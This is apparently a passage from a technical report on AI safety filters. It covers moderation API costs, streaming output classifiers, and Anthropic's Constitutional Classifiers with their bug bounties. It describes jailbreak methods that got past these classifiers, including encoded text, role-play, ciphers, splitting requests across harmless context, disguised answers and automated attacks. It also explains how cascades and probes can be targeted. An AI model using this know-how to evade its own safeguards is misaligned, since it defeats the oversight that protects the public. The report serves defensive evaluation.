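The leading systems for checking answers differed more in cost and delay than in catch rate:

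| Filter | Harmful answers caught | False positive rate | Seconds per check | Cost per 1,000 checks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ministral 3B (general) | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 | $0.014 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (specialised) | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 | $0.086 |
| GPT-5.2 (general) | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 | $0.950 |
| gpt-oss-120b (general) | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 | $0.107 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen (specialised) | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 | $0.243 |

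For a service with 10 million exchanges a day, GPT-5.2 would cost $9,500 a day and Qwen3Guard would cost $860, or about $110 if it processed answers in batches. Ministral would cost $140, but its false positive rate of 6.9% would mean about 690,000 wrong flags a day.

Even the 0.0% figures are very uncertain. A filter that makes no mistakes on 300 harmless examples could still wrongly flag up to about 1% of harmless messages, or 100,000 a day on the same service. Waibl and colleagues repeated the test five times, but on the same examples. They also left out borderline prompts, where mistakes are most likely, and did not use real traffic. A company would have to measure the false positive rate on its own users' messages before choosing a filter.

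General models still had the advantage on jailbreaks. GPT-5.4 caught 86.4% of them and wrongly flagged 12.5% of harmless requests written in the form of a jailbreak. The specialised detector Lakera Guard caught 95.3% but flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. Few ordinary users write requests this way, so the false-flag rates are a poor guide to how often a filter would interrupt them. But they suggest that many specialised detectors still respond more to a prompt's form than to its meaning.

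Newer tests also show why the catch rate alone is a poor guide. In *Omni-UBench* (2026), which covers several kinds of media, the small Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 80.3 for safety but only 34.5 for utility, because it classified so many harmless queries as harmful. Two of the top three filters in that benchmark were general-purpose models.

A general model can catch some of the failures of refusal training if it checks its own conversations separately. BELLS found that models often answered questions that they correctly classified as harmful when asked to judge them. But the second check roughly doubles the compute, as one reader of the BELLS results pointed out.

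### Holding text back or withdrawing it later

Any output classifier, general or specialised, delays the answer if it has to check the text before the user sees it. If a model writes a 600-token answer at 60 tokens a second, a service that checks the complete answer first must withhold everything for 10 seconds, plus the time for the check. If it checks every 50 tokens instead, it withholds each piece for less than a second before the check starts.

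Smaller pieces require more checks, in this case 12. If each check re-reads the whole answer so far, the classifier reads 3,900 tokens in total, or 6.5 times the length of the answer. Reading only the newest piece avoids the extra computation but can miss harm that shows only across several pieces. The first Constitutional Classifiers avoid both problems by scoring the answer token by token.

The classifier also has to check each piece at least as fast as the model writes the next one. Qwen3Guard takes 0.13 seconds per check, so the first piece appears after about a second and the rest follow smoothly. GPT-5.2 takes 1.12 seconds per check, longer than the 0.83 seconds the model needs to write 50 tokens. If the service ran these checks one at a time, the last piece would appear after about 14 seconds, later than if it checked the whole answer once at the end.

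Microsoft's Azure cloud service offers OpenAI's models with a filter for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Customers can choose to hold text until it has been checked or to show it immediately and withdraw it if it fails. By default, the service holds text in a buffer and releases it only if it passes, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering*. Some developers dislike the result. AI SDK's troubleshooting page *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* describes text arriving slowly and in big chunks, and passes on users' advice to switch to the option that shows text immediately.

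That alternative is the *asynchronous filter*, which sends text to the user immediately and checks it afterwards. If the filter finds a violation, the stream stops and the developer's app can remove the text it has already shown. Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. At roughly four characters per token, that is 250 tokens, or about four seconds of output in the example above.

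Microsoft's *Content streaming* recommends the default for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous filter for internal development tools and creative writing assistants. Microsoft once limited the asynchronous filter to approved customers, but had opened it to all customers by April 2026.

Removing text that has already been shown can work well when the aim is to protect the user. If a chatbot starts to produce something hateful, removing it after four seconds limits the offence and shows that the company didn't intend it. Removal does little against a user who wants the text, since that person can save each piece as it arrives. In cases of deliberate misuse, a late signal is useful because it lets the company stop the rest of the answer and act on the account.

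OpenAI's moderation API is less useful for streamed answers. A developer can request moderation scores in a call to the main model, but if the answer is streamed, the scores arrive only after the model has finished. To check text before users see it, the developer must either wait for the complete answer or send pieces to the moderation endpoint separately.

Developers still pay for answers that either company's filter blocks. OpenAI's model writes the answer even if the input scores high, and Microsoft charges for the tokens generated before its filter stops the answer. If the filter is down or too slow, Microsoft lets the request through unfiltered and attaches an error message. A developer that would rather show nothing than an unchecked answer has to look for that message.

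### Common harms and expert misuse

General filters work best on harms that are fairly common and easy to recognise from the text. In 2022, Markov and colleagues found self-harm content in 0.04% of prompts, 40 times the rate of misuse in the invented service with 10 million exchanges. A filter with that service's error rates would have a precision of about 44% on self-harm, compared with 1.9% on the service's misuse. Reviewers could handle that level of precision, and a mistake might only show a helpline number to someone who didn't need it.

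For a small company with a consumer app, the moderation API is therefore easy to justify. Each check is free within OpenAI's rate limits, and the API covers the harms most likely to upset users or embarrass the company. If Waibl and colleagues' results hold for its traffic, the company could catch more by running an open filter such as Qwen3Guard, but it would have to pay for the hardware and maintain the system.

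The case for using the API against expert technical misuse is much weaker. It has no category for biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a careful question about growing a pathogen may contain nothing hateful, violent or openly illegal. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because the scores don't measure whether a request is technically dangerous.

A general filter can still help with such misuse by selecting content for a better filter to check. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast models like those behind the moderation API to find content on these topics, which Safety Reasoner then evaluates. In biology, the small models only need to detect the topic, without distinguishing a vaccine researcher from an attacker. Many false alarms are acceptable because each one leads to a second check instead of a blocked answer.

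## The first Constitutional Classifiers: separate filters on input and output

OpenAI's moderation API has no category for chemistry or biology, where a single capable user could do the most damage. Anthropic built its first Constitutional Classifiers, which it described in January 2025, to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They pair an input classifier with an output classifier, and either can stop the exchange.

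### From a written constitution to training data

The *constitution* is a list, in ordinary English, of the kinds of content the classifiers should block or allow. Sharma and colleagues published the one they used for chemical weapons. The harmful part covers acquiring, producing and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and getting around the rules on buying them. The harmless part is much longer and includes high-school chemistry, cleaning products and batteries. It also includes counterfeiting money and hacking, because these classifiers target only chemical weapons and Claude's refusal training handles other crimes.

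Then a version of Claude trained to be helpful, but not to refuse, writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes accidental refusals. The researchers create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and they add ordinary harmless text from contractors. This avoids the shortage of harmful examples that OpenAI faced when it built its moderation API, because Anthropic can generate as many as it needs, even of requests that almost nobody sends. Anthropic can also change what the classifiers block by editing the list and retraining them.

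Including examples generated from the harmless categories improved the classifiers' robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40%, probably because of how the researchers set the thresholds. They chose thresholds that would catch as many jailbreaks as possible while blocking only a small, fixed share of harmless text. A classifier that confuses ordinary chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a high threshold to stay within that limit, and a high threshold lets more attacks through.

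### Judging an unfinished answer

Claude streams its answers, so the output classifier has to judge each one before it is complete, when the opening words may reveal very little. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of an answer that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could become a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. If the classifier stops the answer there, it may cut off a harmless chemistry lesson, but if it waits for more text, it may stop a harmful procedure too late.

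Anthropic's solution is to train the output classifier to predict how the answer will end. Each training answer has one label, *y*, which is 1 if the complete text is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The classifier produces an estimate *p_k* after every token *k*, and training compares each of these estimates with the label for the whole text:

loss = λ × L_text + Σ BCE(y, p_k), summed over every token k

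BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. The researchers add *L_text*, the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, to keep the model from fitting the labels too closely, and λ sets its weight. If three in ten training answers with a certain opening are harmful, the average BCE for that opening is lowest when the classifier's estimate is 0.3. The score therefore predicts whether the full answer will be harmful, and it can rise before the harmful part appears.

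A single high score ends the answer, even if the next score would have been low. During training, the researchers therefore gradually replace the current estimate with the highest estimate so far. A harmless answer with a single spike then incurs a penalty for all the tokens that follow, which teaches the classifier to give a high score only when it has good evidence. Using the highest estimate from the start made training unstable, because only one token in each answer guided the learning.

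In a later system, Lenin and colleagues instead label the tokens of a harmful answer as safe until the harm begins and as unsafe from there on. The streaming model in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) also classifies each token as the main model produces it. Token-level labels give the classifier a more precise target, but it learns to react to harm instead of forecasting it.

Lenin and colleagues also found that a streaming classifier can learn to judge the question instead of the answer if it receives both. Their first version mostly did this. Given a safe and an unsafe answer to the same question, it classified both correctly in only 13.9% of cases. Anthropic's output classifier can't make this mistake because it never receives the question, but it may miss a harmful answer that makes sense only alongside the question. Anthropic tried to cover this gap by training the input classifier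 to block attempts to set up a code with Claude, whatever the code is for.

Sharma and colleagues checked how often the output classifier stopped an answer too late. They ran the later, chemical-weapons version of the system on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, and it blocked 96.7%. They then cut off each answer that the output classifier had blocked where streaming would have stopped, and had a language model judge the part a user would have seen. That part was already harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of attempts. Late stopping was a smaller problem than the 3.3% of attempts that the system never blocked.

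Stopping the stream also depends on the software around the classifier. In Anthropic's first large test, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made it look as if one participant had beaten the system completely.

### The bug bounty on the prototype

That first test was a bug bounty, in which Anthropic paid outsiders to break a prototype. It invited 405 of 800 applicants and counted 183 as active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and had at least three blocked by the classifiers. Participants had two months to find one jailbreak that would make Claude answer ten forbidden questions about CBRN weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000. Anthropic estimated from usage logs that they spent about 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so it usually gives the total as over 3,000 hours.

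A grading model counted an answer as successful if it had at least half as much relevant detail as answers from a Claude model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports met this standard on all ten questions, although nine met it on more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required a level of detail similar to the unguarded model's, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all their reports.

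Many of the successes were less useful than their scores suggest. Participants often reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or got Claude to write so much that the grader found enough matching details. Sharma and colleagues concluded that attackers had targeted the grading, the weakest part of the test.

Simon Willison (2025) objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks, since one that works on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic's reply would presumably be that making a weapon takes many steps. In a simple model of this, Sharma and colleagues gave someone with an unguarded Claude a 95% chance of completing each step. For the guarded system they used their best attacker's results, with a 60% chance of getting full detail on a step and a 40% chance of getting half, which would lower the chance of completing the step to 50%. The overall chance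 per step is then

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

For a 50-step project, they report that the safeguards reduce the chance of success by a factor of roughly 100,000, but for a 10-step project, the chance falls only from about 60% to about 7%. In the model, a failed step also ends the project, whereas a real person could ask a follow-up question and try again. Willison's objection therefore has some force for shorter projects, or for people who already know most of the steps.

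The researchers also replayed a sample of the bounty prompts against different combinations of safeguards:

| Safeguards on Claude | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---:|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The success rate was low even without safeguards, probably because participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. Refusal training made little difference to these attacks. The input classifier stopped most of them, and the output classifier stopped three-quarters of the rest.

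The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is more than any company could accept. Alex Robey, a Carnegie Mellon researcher who took part in the bounty, recalls in SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (2025) that it often refused basic, harmless questions about biology and chemistry. A filter that blocks nearly half of ordinary traffic should be hard to get past, so the bounty is weak evidence of how well a usable filter would do.

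### A later version and its costs

Sharma and colleagues then built a version that was practical for a company to run. They expanded the harmless part of the constitution, reset the thresholds and limited the subject to chemical weapons. They also trained both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet they had used for the prototype.

Sharma and colleagues tested this version automatically with 10,000 jailbreak prompts. They report that 86% of the attempts succeeded against Claude without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. Some of the prompts used methods that the researchers had kept out of the training data, so the improvement didn't come only from recognizing familiar attacks. But the prompts were fixed in advance, whereas a person can study each failure and try something else.

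On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the true increase may still be above zero. The invented service handles 10 million exchanges a day and receives 100 harmful requests a day. If the same increase applied to each exchange, the service would make 38,000 more refusals a day.

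The false positives also mostly affect people who work in chemistry. Claude refused 3.6% of conversations about chemistry, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem is that small models are not good enough at advanced chemistry to identify what is dangerous. A company can reduce false positives by spending more on compute.

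The compute overhead was an estimated 23.7%, based on Anthropic's prices per token and the length of real conversations. In a sample of 1,000, the average input was 19,323 tokens long and the average answer 607, since the input can include the earlier conversation and any attached documents. The two classifiers were the same size, and each processed its own side of the exchange once. The input classifier therefore processed about 97% of the tokens and probably accounted for a similar share of the overhead, which would mean the output classifier added less than one percentage point.

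An output classifier can therefore be very cheap to run on a service where inputs are long and answers are short. The estimate assumes that the classifier processes each complete answer once, so a streaming version that re-reads the answer as it grows could cost much more.

### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to break a version of the system. The test had eight questions about chemical weapons, and 13,960 people tried it. Anthropic's main figures cover the 339 people who got past at least the first question. This group spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

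No participant got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and relied on parts of the answer to the last question. The other two had no single method that worked on every question. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

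The successful methods included encoded text, role-play and harmless substitutes for dangerous words. In a SecurityInfoWatch article published as the demonstration began, Yuekang Li, a jailbreak researcher at the University of New South Wales, had predicted that encoded text would get past this kind of filter.

Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours to break the system, and 50 on average. Even after they had answered seven questions, the eighth took at least three more hours, so a method that worked on most of the questions didn't automatically work on the rest. Their answers tended to be less detailed than an unguarded model's, although this is partly because they moved on as soon as they had passed.

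The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon could find that out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In a real attack, it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and retrain them against new attacks. But participants had only a week, which made the demonstration harder.

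### Why the results don't belong to one system

The best figures come from two different filters, one that withstood 3,000 hours of attack and another that refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic, and no single filter was shown to do both.

| System | Built to block | Result against attackers | Effect on ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty prototype | CBRN weapons | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours | Refused about 44% of traffic |
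| Retrained version | CBRN weapons | Fewer successes than the prototype on a sample of the bounty prompts | About 1.74% false positives |
| Later version | Chemical weapons | 4.4% of automated attacks succeeded | 0.38 points more refusals |
| Public demonstration | Chemical weapons | One universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours | No public figure |

The retrained version is the fairest comparison with the prototype, because it covered the same subject. Its false positive rate of 1.74% was much lower than the prototype's, but more than four times the 0.38 points that people usually quote. Nobody in the bounty could attack it directly, so its good results on old prompts don't show that it would have blocked new ones. The standards for a successful attack also differed, with the automated test counting an answer that covered a quarter of the relevant topics and the bounty requiring half the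 detail.

Anthropic has itself blurred the difference. Its announcement of the successor system, *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, gives the 86%, 4.4%, 23.7% and 0.38% figures as the first generation's results, along with a bug bounty that found one universal jailbreak. That bounty result fits the public demonstration, since the original bounty found none.

### Deployment with Claude Opus 4

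Anthropic first released a model with these protections in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. Its internal policy requires safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make CBRN weapons. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 was such a model, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the measures covered only extended help with CBRN weapons. They weren't meant to stop other kinds of misuse, jailbreaks that work on only a few questions, or requests for single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), so the chemical-weapons results above came from a system with a different target.

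Narrow classifiers don't affect most users, but they can still block legitimate work at a vaccine laboratory. Anthropic therefore exempted some organisations from certain blocks. Its staff checked that each organisation was legitimate, had basic security and had followed the usage policy, and continued to monitor it afterwards. These exemptions prevent false positives for the users most affected by them, but they take staff time and create a risk that someone steals an exempt customer's credentials.

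Anthropic expected some attackers to get past the classifiers, so much of its plan was to detect when they did. Anthropic (2025) announced a new bug bounty with rewards of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks. Outside firms searched public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials. Larger classifiers also reviewed conversations afterwards.

To respond to a new jailbreak, Anthropic had a language model write many variations of it and retrained the classifier on them. Anthropic tested this method on about 16,000 prompts from the earlier bounty, training on the first half and measuring the success rate of attacks from the second. The rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took an hour or two, although deploying it could take days. Retraining also raised false positives on GPQA's biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.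 If each retraining adds a few percentage points, a company that keeps retraining will also have to keep generating harmless examples to bring the false positive rate back down.

It is less clear how well the launch version worked. A release candidate blocked 99.7% of 10,000 prompts that applied known jailbreak methods to 25 biology questions. It also blocked 98.3% of the successful attacks from an earlier bounty, compared with 93.1% for the prototype. However, these were all old attacks. Anthropic also acknowledged that the classifiers in service were smaller than those in the public demonstration and had a lower false-positive target, so they might be easier to beat. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment*, a commentary on the launch, reports that the research group FAR AI found a simple universal jailbreak in a six-hour test.

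Even a successful jailbreak may not help an attacker much. In one trial, Anthropic split 24 people with a scientific background but no biology experience into three groups of eight and asked each person to plan how to obtain a dangerous virus. One group had a safeguarded model and a working jailbreak, one had an unguarded model, and one had only the internet. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet-only group, and the group with the unguarded model did significantly better. With groups this small, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak, and Anthropic warns that other jailbreaks may degrade the model's answers less.

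Anthropic expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would exist on no more than one day in every five to ten. Over a two-month project, that could still mean 6 to 12 days of access. Whether this is acceptable depends on how attackers work. An attacker who needs advice after each failed experiment would lose most of the help, but one who can save up questions for a day when a jailbreak is available would lose much less.

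Anthropic described the launch system's compute overhead as moderate but didn't publish a figure. The company replaced the design within a year, after further tests showed that attackers could exploit the separation between the input and output classifiers.

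## Constitutional Classifiers++: cutting the cost of screening every exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that replaced Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers. The new system had to resist attacks that exploited the separation and use little enough compute to screen every exchange. Most of its design follows from the compute limit.

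### Two ways around separate filters

Further testing of the first-generation design revealed two general kinds of attack. In one, the attacker splits a harmful request into pieces and scatters them through a large harmless context. The input classifier does not flag the pieces, and the model reassembles them. In the other, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so that it makes sense only when read with the prompt.

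Both kinds of attack give the model extra work, so its answers tend to get worse. The researchers measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, using two attacks that split the request and disguised the answer. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the first attack left the model barely better than guessing, and the second left it with about half its usual advantage over guessing.

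This loss, known as the *jailbreak tax*, can limit what an attacker gains when the classifiers miss an attack, but it seems to be smaller in newer models. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy fell by up to 91% under one attack, and that more capable models didn't lose less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested them on five biology and general science benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Opus 4.6, set to think for as long as possible, lost 7.7%. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, and part of the difference was that the stronger models could decode ciphers that Haiku could not.

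Some of the tax remains on harder tasks. Performance fell more on questions that required several steps of reasoning than on questions that tested recall. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training fell by 40% on average. Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the tax when arguing that a model is safe to release.

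### Reading the answer alongside the question

Anthropic first replaced the two separate filters with a single exchange classifier. It scores the prompt before the model answers, then scores the answer in small batches of tokens, each time taking into account the whole conversation so far. It can reuse its computation for earlier text, so it doesn't process the prompt again for every batch.

Screening the whole exchange makes disguised answers easier to recognise, because the classifier also receives the instructions for the disguise. It also helps with requests split into pieces. The model often reassembles the pieces in its answer, and the result tends to resemble the coded text that the classifier has learned to block. The change required no special training. The researchers ran their existing input classifier, fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, on whole exchanges.

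The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the separate filters. In this comparison, the old output classifier was a smaller model, while the new design uses the Haiku-sized model to screen the answers too.

Bounty participants then tried to get answers to eight questions about CBRN weapons. The researchers counted a *high-risk vulnerability* when one attack worked on more than five of the questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Participants found 13 of these in about 695,000 queries to the old design, and 2 in about 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. Four attacks on the old design worked on all eight questions, and participants reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

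The old system protected Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the new one protected Claude Opus 4. The researchers don't think this difference affects the comparison much, because their earlier work suggested that the classifiers matter more than the model they protect.

### Putting a smaller classifier first

The next step was a cascade of two exchange classifiers, a smaller one followed by a larger one. Suppose the first classifier costs *c1* per exchange, the second costs *c2*, and the first passes on a share *p* of exchanges. The average cost is then

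c = c1 + p × c2

Anthropic's first-stage classifier cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so

c = 0.33 × c2 + 0.10 × c2 = 0.43 × c2

The cascade therefore costs 43% as much as running the larger classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 33 of those 43 percentage points, or about 77% of the total, the share the paper reports. Sending half as many exchanges to the larger classifier would lower the total only to 38%, whereas halving the cost of the first stage would lower it to about 27%.

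In practice, the new system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. An updated second-stage classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, cut compute threefold by itself, partly because it came with a more efficient software pipeline. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade, somewhat less than the 2.3 the formula predicts.

False alarms at the first stage do little harm, because a flagged exchange only goes to a second check, which adds some delay. On the hypothetical service with 10 million exchanges a day, the first stage would flag a million, nearly all of them harmless.

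An attack that the first stage misses is a bigger problem, because the second stage never receives it. If the first stage flags 95% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 90%. An attacker could also target the weaker classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic project, that a prompt the weak model misclassifies as harmless will never reach the strong one. Anthropic therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in its internal test data.

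### Using the model's own activations

Since most of the remaining cost was in the first stage, Anthropic looked for a way to make that stage almost free. It turned to probes, which reuse activations that the main model has already computed. A *linear probe* multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z_t = W · ψ_t + b

Here *ψ_t* is the list of activations at token *t*, *W* is the list of weights, and *b* is a constant. The *logistic function*, σ, turns the score *z_t* into an estimated probability of harm.

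For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the probe's sum takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe works best with activations from every layer, and it takes so few operations that there is little reason to leave any out.

A developer could instead retrain only the last layer of the main model as a classifier and reuse the computation from the earlier layers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that this method detected harmful prompts slightly better than a separate classifier that added about 25% to the main model's compute. Their probes added almost no compute and did about as well as a separate classifier that added 2%. Anthropic chose probes for *Constitutional Classifiers++* and changed how it trained them.

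One change deals with isolated high scores. A single odd token can make harmless text look dangerous, so the probe averages its scores over the last *M* tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M

The researchers got the best results with an *M* of about 16. During deployment they use a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because it requires storing only one number between tokens.

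The other change deals with harmless openings. The first generation's output classifier learned to forecast harm, so an opening that often led to a harmful answer got a higher score even if nothing harmful had appeared yet. Anthropic avoids this in the probe by weighting each token's contribution to the loss:

loss = Σ w_t × BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), where w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ)

As in the first generation's loss, *y* is the label and BCE is the penalty. The second sum runs over all scored tokens *s*, so the weights add up to 1. The constant *τ* controls how strongly the loss concentrates on high-scoring tokens. Anthropic set it to 1, which gives a token with a score of 4 about 3,000 times as much weight as one with a score of −4.

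In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore give the harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty, as long as it gives a high score later. In a harmless exchange, any confident false alarm gets most of the weight and a large penalty. The weighted loss also worked better than the first generation's method, which gradually replaced the current estimate with the highest so far.

A probe trained this way might flag an answer later than a classifier trained to forecast harm. The paper's tests on old jailbreaks wouldn't reveal this, because an attack counts as stopped if the classifier flags it at any point, even if the user has already read something harmful.

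The researchers set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. At that setting, the probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks on a set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. That was better than the cascade's smaller text classifier and almost as good as the one based on Haiku 4.5. But the probe wrongly flagged more scientific requests than the text classifiers did, and scientists are the users most likely to suffer from a CBRN filter.

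### Combining the probe and the classifier

The final system runs the probe on every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. It then decides on those exchanges using both scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the system blocks any exchange with a final score above 0. If the probe gives an exchange a score of 3 and the classifier gives it −2, the final score is 0.75 and the system blocks it. If the classifier's score is −4 instead, the final score is −0.15 and the system allows it.

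Combining two classifiers' scores helps only if the classifiers make different mistakes. The researchers compared how each classifier ranked the same jailbreak attempts by how suspicious they looked. The probe's ranking correlated less with the Haiku-based classifier's than the smaller text classifier's did, although all three were trained on similar data. Together, the probe and the Haiku-based classifier let through substantially fewer attacks than either did alone, while pairing the two text classifiers helped only modestly.

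The researchers chose the weights in this comparison using the same attacks they tested on, which would normally exaggerate the benefit. The exaggeration is probably small here, because equal weights worked almost as well.

The paper compares four systems, with the compute of the first-generation design set to 100:

| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Share of traffic refused |
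|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe with classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is relative to the old safeguard's compute, not the main model's. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to Claude Opus 4's compute, compared with 23.7% for the original Constitutional Classifiers. The reduction comes mainly from replacing the first stage. Because the probe uses almost no compute, the formula for the cascade reduces to *p* × *c2*, and the total depends almost entirely on how many exchanges the probe escalates.

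### What the 0.05% measures

In December 2025, Anthropic measured how often the final system would refuse by running it in a *shadow deployment* on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, where it scored real exchanges without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a second check, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. On the service with 10 million exchanges a day, that would mean 550,000 second checks and 5,000 refusals daily.

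Anthropic's announcement describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, which makes it a flag rate. The difference in definition hardly changes the number. However, neither source reports how many flagged exchanges were actually harmful, so the system's precision is unknown.

The announcement also describes the result as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%, but that figure is for the version for chemical weapons. Anthropic's first-generation CBRN system refused 0.073% of production traffic. Against that figure, refusals fell by about a third, and the exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade both refused less traffic than the final system. These comparisons are also rough, because the figures for the earlier systems come from their first week in service and cover different periods. The evidence for lower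 compute is much stronger than the evidence for fewer refusals.

The 0.05% refusal rate also covers only screening for CBRN weapons, a subject most people never discuss with a chatbot. If 1% of traffic is about biology or chemistry and all the refusals fall within it, the system would refuse 5% of those exchanges, and a biologist would run into refusals often.

Screening for more subjects also flags more traffic. If the company built similar classifiers for two other subjects, and each flagged a different 0.05% of traffic, the total would rise to 0.15%. The rate could be much higher for a subject such as cybersecurity, where legitimate and harmful requests can look alike.

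### How strong is the robustness ranking?

Participants found fewer high-risk vulnerabilities per query in each successive system. But the counts are small, especially for the final system, which had only one. If the final system were exactly as easy to break as the first-generation design, 14 vulnerabilities spread at random over the queries to both would put about three in the final system on average. The chance of one or none would be

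0.778^14 + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778^13 ≈ 15%

where 0.222 is the final system's share of the queries. A result this good could easily be luck, so the final system's lead over the first generation isn't well established.

There is better evidence that exchange classifiers in general are an improvement. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 4.5% of the time. Both calculations assume that queries succeed independently and with equal probability. Attackers send many variations of the same idea, so the true uncertainty is larger.

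Anthropic also changed the bounty for the two-stage cascade and the final system. It replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions along with the grading criteria. It raised the maximum reward to $35,000, but paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. The samples probably helped attackers, while the lower payments may have discouraged them from developing or reporting partial successes, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

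The number of queries is also an imperfect measure of effort. A script can send thousands of similar queries, which lowers the number of discoveries per query without testing anything new. The comparison changes when effort is measured in hours, since the one high-risk attack on the final system took 30 hours to find and those on the two-stage cascade took 33 hours on average.

The most encouraging result is that no participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. But the bounty for the two-stage cascade also produced no single jailbreak that drew answers to all eight questions in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would give. *Constitutional Classifiers++* mentions only in a footnote that experts working outside that bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort. A capable group with better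 tools may therefore still break a system that withstood everyone in a bounty.

Later results confirm that automated attacks are a serious threat. In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues reported one that improves through repeated attempts without access to the classifier's internals. On 25 harmful biology prompts, it evaded Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier 92–100% of the time, depending on which of three Claude models wrote the answers. It lowered Opus 4.6's performance on the science benchmarks by only 2%, so the jailbreak tax offered almost no protection here.

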